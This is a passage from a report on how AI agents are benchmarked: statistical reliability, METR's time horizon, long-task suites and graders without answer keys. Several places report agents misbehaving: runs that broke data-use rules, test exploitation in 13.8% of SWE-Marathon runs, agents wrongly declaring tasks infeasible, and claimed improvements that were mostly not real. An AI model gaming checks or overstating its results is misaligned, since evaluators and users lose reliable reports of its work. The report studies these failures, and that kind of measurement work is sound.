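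Liu and Han could detect a 5-point gap four times out of five with 445 tasks, but with 45 they would have detected a gap of about 12 points only half the time. Many published claims that one scaffold beats another are based on smaller gaps than these.

More passes over a fixed set of tasks can reveal smaller differences between agents. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gap on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would typically take nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point gap would take 36. At $3.26 per attempt at a task, nine passes by each of two agents would cost about $29,000, and 36 passes by each would cost about $117,000. The result would still apply only to those 500 tasks.

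A team that cares about only one job has the same problem but can't average its results over many tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored the results on a million flights the agents had never seen. For a typical pairing, scores varied more between identical runs than average scores varied between the six pairings. If a team had tried two of the pairings three times each, the worse one would have scored higher between 28% and 44% of the time.

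Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. At $0.08 a run, 113 runs of each of two agents cost about $18, and at $1.86 they cost about $420. Repetition is affordable for short jobs with cheap models, but someone evaluating an expensive frontier model can't substitute a cheap one.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate of 60% could mean that an agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, or that it has a 60% chance on every task. Two measures help to tell these apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c out of m runs of a task, the estimates for that task are:

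pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. For example, if an agent succeeds in six of eight runs on a task, the eight runs form 28 possible pairs. Both runs succeed in 15 of those pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 54% and pass@2 is 96%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

Pass@k suits work where someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as code with thorough tests. Customer service gives each customer only one attempt, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to suit it. The agents in *τ-bench* deal with simulated shoppers and airline passengers, and a program checks whether the shop's or airline's records end up correct.

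On the shop tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single run, but it succeeded on all eight runs of a task only about 25% of the time. This drop became a well-known illustration of how unreliable agents are. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row would be 0.61⁸, or just under 2%. The actual figure was much higher, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty. The figures would fit an agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks and had about a 48% chance per run on each of the others, although many other mixtures are possible.

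Recent models show the same pattern. *RideWay* (2026) gave 24 models three attempts at each of 58 tasks. In the second-best group of six models, 75.5% of attempts succeeded. On average, these models succeeded at least once on 91% of tasks and all three times on 58%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, those figures would have been about 99% and 43%.

Results on a single task can be more erratic. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third. With only one run of each, either model could have looked better.

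A high pass^k doesn't by itself show that an agent is useful. Hugging Face notes that an agent that does nothing would pass 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, presumably because the right response was often to leave the booking unchanged. It would pass the same tasks every time, so its pass^8 would also be 38%, which is higher than GPT-4o's score of about 35% on a single run.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released over about two years, five times on each task. They used GAIA and the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. They scored each task's consistency as:

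Consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

A task that the agent always solves or always fails gets a consistency score of 1, and one that it solves half the time gets 0. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. Consistency stayed low even among recent models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. A broader measure of reliability also covers how well the agent handles reworded instructions and tool faults, and how well it judges its own chances of success. This measure improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

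The τ-bench results are rough because there were only 26 tasks and one scaffold per benchmark. Using only five runs also distorts the consistency score. An agent with exactly a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly. Even so, the lack of progress on GAIA's 165 tasks suggests that higher average scores haven't brought equally large gains in reliability.

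A high enough average success rate guarantees reliability. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs must have a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task) of at least 92%, however its failures are spread across tasks. But at 60% or 80%, agents with the same average can differ widely in reliability, and telling them apart takes several runs per task.

Running an agent several times and keeping the best result is useful in practice if someone checks how the agent got it. In the flight-delay study, keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules reliably improved the program. But 10 of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules on how agents could use the data. Those 10 included the seven highest scores, so a team that picked the top score without checking would probably have chosen a run that broke the rules.

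### Scaffolds, budgets and changing services

More runs don't help if two testers have unknowingly run different experiments. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on live digital tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 of 77 tasks (32.5%) in a scaffold called Codex but only 10 (13.0%) in another called Qwen Code, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. With the newer GPT-6 Sol, the gap between the same two scaffolds was only five tasks (6.5 points).

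Liu and Han found much smaller effects on bug fixing. Averaged over the four models they tested on the larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points. Perhaps a scaffold matters more when the agent has to navigate live websites than when everything it needs is in a folder of code. But they also found large effects for particular combinations of scaffold and model. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two with one Qwen model, largely because it didn't continue replies that hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

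*Harness-Bench* (2026) reports a similar reversal on 26 tasks that involve images and other media. Kimi-K3 scored 60.9 in Claude Code and 28.1 in Codex, where it also cost more. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 52.9 in Claude Code and 71.2 in Codex, at about half the cost. The best scaffold depends on the model, so scores should be reported with both.

A report of an agent's result also needs to name the scaffold's version. Popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. They describe another study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, although only the tester's set-up work had changed.

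Reasoning budgets are also hard to match. The software that Kapoor and colleagues used to run models from different companies set "high" reasoning to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI doesn't say what "high" means for its own. Two agents set to "high" may therefore get very different reasoning budgets.

Sometimes the model changes without notice. On the day a newer version of DeepSeek R1 came out, Together AI, which runs open-weight models for customers, switched to it but kept the old name. OpenRouter could send successive requests to copies of a model that stored their numbers with different precision. If a tester sends too many requests at once and the provider refuses them, some scaffolds stop without reporting an error, and the benchmark counts the task as a wrong answer.

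Live websites change between runs too. Bragg and colleagues reduce this problem when testing agents on scientific research by giving every agent the same search tools, which can hide papers published after a set date so that a later tester can search nearly the same literature. Liu and Han blocked web access in their bug-fixing study. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts.

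### Who can pay, and the case for sharing run records

Kapoor and colleagues ran most of the evaluations for their leaderboard only once because they couldn't afford more. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs per task would have raised their bill from $40,000 to $320,000. Kapoor's team has since stopped testing new models for the leaderboard to concentrate on reliability. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost more than $75,000 for a single agent.

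Companies that build frontier models can easily pay such sums, but university groups, government institutes and journalists often can't. The most precise measurements may therefore come from the companies with the most to gain from them. Outsiders who have the money may still need permission to spend it. Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's highest tier had a default limit of $5,000 a month, and that larger tests needed special approval.

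Companies sometimes help by donating access. OpenAI gave credits to Kapoor and colleagues, and both OpenAI and Google gave credits to Rabanser and colleagues. Neither study seems lenient toward its donors, but a tester who depends on free access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Sharing the records of each run would let evaluators do more with the same money. A developer, a university group and an auditor may all pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, and each may publish only an average. Kapoor and colleagues released all their logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens. Ndzomga used existing results like these to study shorter benchmarks, and so didn't have to pay to repeat the runs.

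Even a list of which tasks an agent passed is much more useful than its average score, because a second team can test a new agent on the same tasks and make a paired comparison without paying to rerun the old one. The team would need to know the scaffold, budget, model version and date, because an old record is a poor baseline if any of these has changed. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has proposed a standard format for such records called Every Eval Ever, with software that converts logs from common testing tools.

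Full logs also let others find mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on τ-bench runs before an automated search of their logs showed that one of the benchmark's official scaffolds was giving agents examples from the test itself. The scores alone would have suggested only that the agents were better at customer service. The researchers threw out those results.

Publishing full logs from a private test would reveal its questions, and logs from a public test could contaminate it further if developers trained on them. A tester can avoid both problems by publishing only the result for each numbered task, along with its cost and settings. Readers could still make paired comparisons and calculate error bars, but they couldn't have found the leaked examples in τ-bench from that data alone.

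## How much agency can a fixed set of tasks capture?

Testers can run an agent repeatedly on one task only if they can restore the same starting conditions before each run. They also need to know in advance what will count as success. These two requirements limit how much of a real job a benchmark task can include.

Suppose a programmer has to deal with customers' complaints that a shop's online checkout is slow. She first decides whether this matters more than the other problems on her list. The complaints don't name the slow page, so she asks which one it is. The payments team owns some of the code and wants a different fix. Three weeks later, a shortcut she took breaks refunds, and she has to repair the damage. The benchmark version of this job would be a folder of code and an instruction to make one page load in under two seconds without breaking any existing test.

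The programming may be equally hard in both versions, but in the benchmark version the agent doesn't choose which problem to solve. If one agent speeds up the checkout and another decides that refunds are more urgent, no automatic test can measure which choice was better.

Turning a job into a fixed task can remove the agent's chance to ask questions, because someone would have to answer them and might not answer every agent in the same way. Testers instead put everything the agent needs into the instructions. The task can also leave out people the agent would have to deal with, such as a payments team, because they remember earlier agents and testers can't reset them between runs. Some benchmarks simulate people, as τ-bench does with customers, but a simulated customer's behaviour can also vary from run to run.

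Finally, the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes for weeks. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) describe DeepRed, a benchmark in which agents break into deliberately vulnerable computers. After each run, the software restores the agent's machine to a clean copy, which deletes its command history, temporary files and any login credentials it created. This keeps the runs independent, but no agent starts a run with problems it caused in an earlier one.

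A long task can still test much of what agency involves.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known attempt to measure agency repeatably. The time horizon is the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Longer tasks usually involve more planning and more chances to go wrong, so length is a rough measure of the agency a task requires.

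METR starts by timing contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

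Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so:

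50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

If the best fit for an agent is α = 4.9 and β = 0.7, its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and each doubling of a task's length roughly halves its odds of success.

| Time a person needs | α − β log₂(t) | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 2.8 | 94% |
| 32 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes | −1.4 | 20% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, only a quarter of the 50% horizon.

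A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work before it fails. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon may also solve some two-hour tasks reliably and fail others reliably, rather than having an even chance on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, it looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

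### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails. As agents improve, those tasks have to get longer, and timing people on them becomes very expensive. If four people attempt a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for 160 hours of skilled work, and it gets no completion time from those who fail. A hundred such tasks would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

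METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the others. Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon was 320 minutes on the new suite, with an interval from 170 to 729, compared with 289 minutes on the old one, with an interval from 110 to 1,268.

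The new tasks also changed the trend. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the doubling time of the best horizon, measured since 2023, shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the suite better overall, but the measured speed of progress still depends somewhat on which tasks the testers have.

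The larger suite was out of date within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the specific number literally. METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated in its progress report for that month.

A rough calculation shows how having few long tasks makes the interval so wide. If an agent's true horizon is 12 hours and the suite has only 15 tasks of about that length, the standard error of its success rate on those tasks is 13 percentage points. With the slope in the example above, the estimated horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 33 hours. With 150 such tasks, the range would narrow to between 9 and 16 hours.

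The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Opus 4.6's figure was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. It said the chart had done much to make progress seem to be accelerating. But GPT-5.2's figure of about six hours falls inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Because both models were tested on the same tasks, the claim that Opus 4.6 was better is more secure than the claim that it was twice as good.

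In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported results on a new suite in November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A week is far beyond what the January suite could measure. However, the figure's accuracy depends on the estimated lengths of the longest tasks, and few people may have been timed completing them.

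Many users would also want to know how long a task can be if an agent must succeed 99% of the time. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that measuring this length, the 99% horizon, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

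### Disputes over the measure

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the time a person needs for a task predicts how hard it is for AI. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a flexible curve instead of the straight-line relationship in METR's formula. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but made almost no difference for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

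The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's estimate. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the times might lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. One likely reason for such inflation is that errors in the times flatten the fitted curve. For an agent that solves most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

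METR averages people's completion times over successful attempts only, which leaves out people who struggled and gave up. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%. If those completion times were systematically off by as much as two people's times usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

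The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This makes sense because if every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The trend could still be wrong if the error grows with task length. This might happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data from METR.

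A more basic objection is that the tasks don't resemble most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that automatically marked tests favour well-defined tasks. He also compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work.

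Naam estimated that frontier models in early September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. OpenAI's central estimate for its internal tasks was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9 minutes, so Naam's estimate was 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam matched the models more closely, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

Naam inferred the horizons in this comparison from an index that combines many benchmarks; METR didn't measure them. He also acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, errors in the human times alone are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap.

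METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real paid work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also says that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, though someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

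METR's main defence is that the trend extends beyond its own suite. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons were very different. Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that horizons for operating a computer through its screen are 10 to 100 times shorter than for work with text. A horizon of 12 hours on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence of how long a task the same agent could manage in another job.

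### Suites of very long tasks

Instead of adding a few long tasks to a large suite, some researchers have built suites that contain nothing else. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, collected 20 projects that they estimate would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. In one, the agent builds a C compiler, and the tests compare its output with that of an established compiler. In another, it builds a chat service like Slack. They list the size of several benchmarks and the median number of steps each takes:

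| Benchmark | Tasks | Median steps |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 187 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | 583 |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | 824 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 2,347 |

Each SWE-Marathon task comes with a human-written solution, which proves the task is possible. Most include visible tests that the agent can use as it works, but stricter hidden tests decide the result. For products such as the chat service, another AI agent also operates the finished program on screen. Before accepting a task, the makers usually watched three trial runs and had an agent look for ways to cheat.

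None of the 13 combinations of model and scaffold solved more than 30% of the tasks. Agents often checked their own work poorly, declared a task infeasible or stopped too early. A short bug fix would probably not reveal these failures of agency, because it gives an agent much less to keep track of and far fewer chances to quit.

Long runs also give agents more time to look for shortcuts. Desai and colleagues found attempts to exploit the tests or the environment in 13.8% of runs. To find these attempts, they had to search the full record of all 1,300 runs with a model judge's help, which adds to the cost of the test.

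An average run used 27.2 million tokens, which would cost about $136 at Claude Opus 4.8's list price of $5 per million input tokens, before any discount for repeated text. Running each of the 20 tasks five times would cost about $13,600. Even then, because there are so few tasks, a 30% success rate would have a standard error of up to 10 percentage points as an estimate of how the agent would do on new projects.

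For each task, the agents still get a goal, acceptance criteria, a fresh environment and a time limit of two to ten hours. They have no colleagues and never learn how well their design works when someone asks for a new feature.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) restores some of that last part. Each of its 69 tasks is a series of large requests, and the agent has to build each one on the code it wrote for the previous ones. The agent has several hours for each request, and the reference solutions run to tens of thousands of lines.

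Agents are harder to compare when they build on their own code over a series of requests. By the third request, two agents are working on different programs, so the request may be much harder for one of them. The overall score can fairly include that difference, since each agent caused its own difficulties, but the score on the third request alone doesn't show which agent is better at that kind of work. The requests also have to be defined well enough for tests to grade the results, so the agent still doesn't choose what to build.

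### Partial credit

Another problem is that pass-or-fail scoring hides partial progress on very hard tasks. An agent that builds most of a working compiler can get the same zero as one that builds nothing. In early trials of DeepRed, no agent fully broke into any of the ten main target computers, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given every agent a zero.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues used published solutions to divide each break-in into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold on the machine. One model summarises the log of a run, and a judge decides which checkpoints the agent reached. The best of ten models completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. The researchers tested only models below a price limit, so the strongest models might have done better.

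Partial credit lets evaluators compare agents that would otherwise all score zero and see where they get stuck. But an agent that passes 35% of the checkpoints may have overcome much less than 35% of the difficulty, because the easy steps often come first. The owner of the target computer may also care only whether the attacker gets full control.

Checkpoints work best when a task has only one solution path, as every DeepRed challenge does. On a more open task, an agent that found a better path could miss most of the checkpoints. Testers could write a separate list of checkpoints for each path they can think of, but the agent may still find another.

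A different approach is to give credit for good working habits. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored 119 existing runs of research tasks this way, without an answer key. A model extracts the agent's claims and actions from the log, and a program checks that every quoted passage appears there. The score is usually the fraction of opportunities that the agent took. For example, an experiment is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion.

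In one run, 33 of 59 checks changed the standing of something the agent had proposed, and 30 of 62 experiments gave a result that the agent read and judged. The agent's score for experiments is the average of these two rates, 0.52. The method also compared the agents' claims with their logged results, and only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real.

This provides evidence about how an agent responds when an idea fails, even on tasks with no known best answer, but it needs a complete record. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.08 for experiments on one set of tasks, while the other models scored between 0.29 and 0.51. Shi and colleagues warn that a model scores low on this measure if its record omits its reasoning, so the score may reflect what the developer lets outsiders see. An agent can also have good habits and still not produce a useful result.

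### Tasks that require judgement

The tasks in METR's November update leave more of the choice of what to do to the model. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

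Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models fell short, but thought much more work was needed. The task is fixed in the sense that METR can give every model the same instruction to design an evaluation, but METR's own staff mark the designs, and researchers elsewhere might have found some of them useful. Since no design passed, counting the useful ones also can't show which model came closest.

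## How can work without an answer key be graded?

METR's researchers had to mark the evaluations that AI models designed because no program could recognise a good one. Much professional work is like this. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a two-page memo on whether to open on Sundays. There is no correct memo to compare it with, but four kinds of grader can still assess it:

| Grader | What it does with the memo | Cost | Consistency | What it misses |
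|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | Checks that the sums add up and the memo fits on two pages | Almost nothing once someone has written the test | Same verdict every time | Whether the advice is sensible |
| Detailed rubric | Splits quality into narrow questions, such as whether the memo counts the extra wages | Many hours to write, then a little time or money per question | High if the questions are narrow | Good ideas that the rubric's author didn't foresee |
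| Expert judge | A retail manager decides whether she would use it | Often an hour or more per piece of work | Experts often disagree | Faults that appear only when someone acts on the advice |
| Model judge | An AI model reads and scores it | Cents to hundreds of dollars | Can change with the order or wording of what it reads | Mistakes that the judge would make itself |

These methods overlap. A rubric only says what to look for, so a program, a person or a model still has to apply it.

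### Automatic tests and maintainers' verdicts

METR's study of SWE-bench Verified measured how far automatic tests fall short of software maintainers' standards. Five models attempted 95 issues each, and about 56% of their patches passed the tests, but METR estimated that maintainers would have merged only about 21%.

METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for the human patches that the maintainers rejected. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate is 35 percentage points before this adjustment and 24 after it.

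The 0.68 comes from only 47 human patches, and METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points, large even at the low end.

The tests also missed an improvement between two Claude models. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on the older Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure, so the number of issues passed rose only from 60 to 63. GPT-5 passed on 61 issues, but its code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

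Few of the tests' errors were rejections of correct patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found many more wrongful rejections, but it covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are likely to be common.

The result was starker in an earlier METR study, in which staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. About 38% of the work passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the model had many more chances to get something wrong.

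### Maintainers' standards as fixed criteria

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to apply maintainers' standards automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The first version had 150 tasks, so writing them took at least 6,000 hours.

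For each task, a maintainer lists the criteria a patch should meet and marks as blockers those whose failure would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it meets every other criterion. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. For example, a patch that passes every blocker but loses 20% of the weight for untidy code scores 0.8.

Several kinds of grader apply the criteria. Ordinary tests check that the program works. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail because a test that passes hasn't detected the fault. A third checks that the patch stays within limits on which files it may touch and how much it may change. A model judge reads the code for style and design. When a valid solution uses a different function name from the one in the tests, another model adapts the tests.

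In one task, the agent must send every warning message in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. Users would see no difference, but the patch is rejected under a blocking criterion because the warning would be split between two places if someone later changed where the function sends its output.

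One maintainer might accept a code change that another would reject. FrontierCode grades such cases by one maintainer's judgment, set in advance and revised after review. This makes the verdict repeatable, but it hides how much reasonable maintainers differ.

Before a task is accepted into FrontierCode, its author tries to pass it with deliberately bad work, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores are spread between 0 and 100%. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than in SWE-Bench Pro, though in one place they use that figure only for bad work that passes. A blind review of passing patches, like METR's, would check the grading more directly.

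Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a fault in one part of a program and a neighbouring part has the same fault, the agent should fix both.

Extra blockers can separate models that used to look alike. Suppose a task has 10 independent blockers, and a strong model has a 95% chance of clearing each one while a weaker model has a 90% chance. The strong model passes 60% of the time and the weaker one 35%. With 14 blockers, they pass 49% and 23% of the time, so the strong model's pass rate falls by about a fifth and the weaker one's by about a third.

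The published scores are even further apart, probably because the tasks also got bigger. The last column comes from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which announced the company's newest coding model on 24 November.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1, October | FrontierCode 2.0, October | FrontierCode 2.0, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | 46.2% |
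| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | – | 43.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | – |
| SWE-2.1 (Cognition) | – | – | 41.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 28.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 25.3% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | – |

Anthropic reported a higher score in November, 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Between October and November, the scores of the four models with results from both months changed by 0.2 to 1.8 points, so a one-point lead means little. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* is an outside description of the previous version, but it takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard.

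Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* takes a similar approach but publishes its tasks. Rigid tests make instructions unrealistically detailed, because the agent's code has to match the tests. A sample task from SWE-Bench Pro is 6,008 characters long and names about 39 pieces of code, while Snorkel AI's sample is a 639-character chat message that names none. In Senior SWE-Bench, an AI agent writes tests to suit each solution, following an expert's recipe. To count as solved, a task must also meet several quality thresholds, including one for unnecessarily long code. Claude Opus 4.8 led an early version of the leaderboard with 24.0%.

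### Thousands of small questions

PaperBench, OpenAI's test of whether agents can replicate machine-learning research, uses a more detailed rubric. It has 8,316 criteria for 20 papers, or about 416 per paper, which OpenAI wrote with the papers' authors. The criteria form a tree in which a broad goal, such as reproducing the main experiment, branches into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to grade yes or no. The score for each goal is the weighted average of the scores below it, so an agent gets credit for the parts of a paper it replicates.

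According to Hugging Face, answering the 416 questions to grade one paper costs $66 (about 16 cents a question) with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and about $830 (about $2 a question) with the larger o1. Grading all 20 papers with o1 would cost about $16,600, twice as much as running the agent.

OpenAI compared two AI judges with expert graders and found that o1, the more expensive one, was only slightly better than o3-mini. The o1 judge scored 0.84 and the o3-mini judge 0.83 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly passing and wrongly failing a criterion and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

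It may seem that a judge's mistakes would cancel out over 416 questions, but even random mistakes distort the total. If the judge gets a fraction e of the answers wrong, and the agent truly meets a fraction s of equally weighted criteria, then on average:

Measured score = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

With e = 0.15, an agent whose true score is 20% gets 29%, because it fails far more often than it succeeds, which gives the judge more chances to pass a failure than to fail a success. An agent whose true score is 40% gets 43%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. The agents stay in the right order, but the weaker one looks much better than it is. A consistently lenient judge would add another error.

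PaperBench also has a version, Code-Dev, that grades the agent's code without running it. This roughly halves the cost of running the agent and cuts the cost of grading to $10 a paper. But a Code-Dev score gives no evidence that the code reproduces the paper's results, which is the purpose of a replication.

### Experts comparing work blind

Most office work has no detailed list of grading criteria. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts instead compare pieces of work and choose the one they prefer. The test covers 44 occupations, from nursing to property management. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with supporting files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

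Another expert in the same occupation then reads the request and ranks two unlabelled responses, one by a person and one by an AI model. Blinding matters because a grader who knows which response came from the model may look harder for its mistakes. Blinding can't be perfect, since experienced graders may recognise a model's typical layout or phrasing.

Two experts who compared the same work agreed 71% of the time. To see what that means, suppose that one piece is truly better and that each expert independently picks it with the same probability q. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

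q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, so q ≈ 0.82

In this simple model, one expert picks the better piece about 82% of the time, and a majority of three picks it about 92% of the time. Adding graders helps less when the experts want different things. One lawyer may prefer a cautious memo and another a decisive one, so the result of a vote depends mostly on who is on the panel.

Panels also take a lot of expert time. Each comparison in GDPval took an expert more than an hour on average. Comparing one model's work with a professional's on the 220 tasks OpenAI has published would take more than 220 hours with one grader per task, or more than 660 with three.

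The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses real freelance projects, such as animations and building designs. For each project, three evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the evaluators accepted the best agent's work on only 2.5% of projects.

The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The 94% figure is good evidence that most of the work was clearly unacceptable, but weak evidence that evaluators could agree on the borderline cases that will matter as agents improve.

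### The same tasks with a model judge

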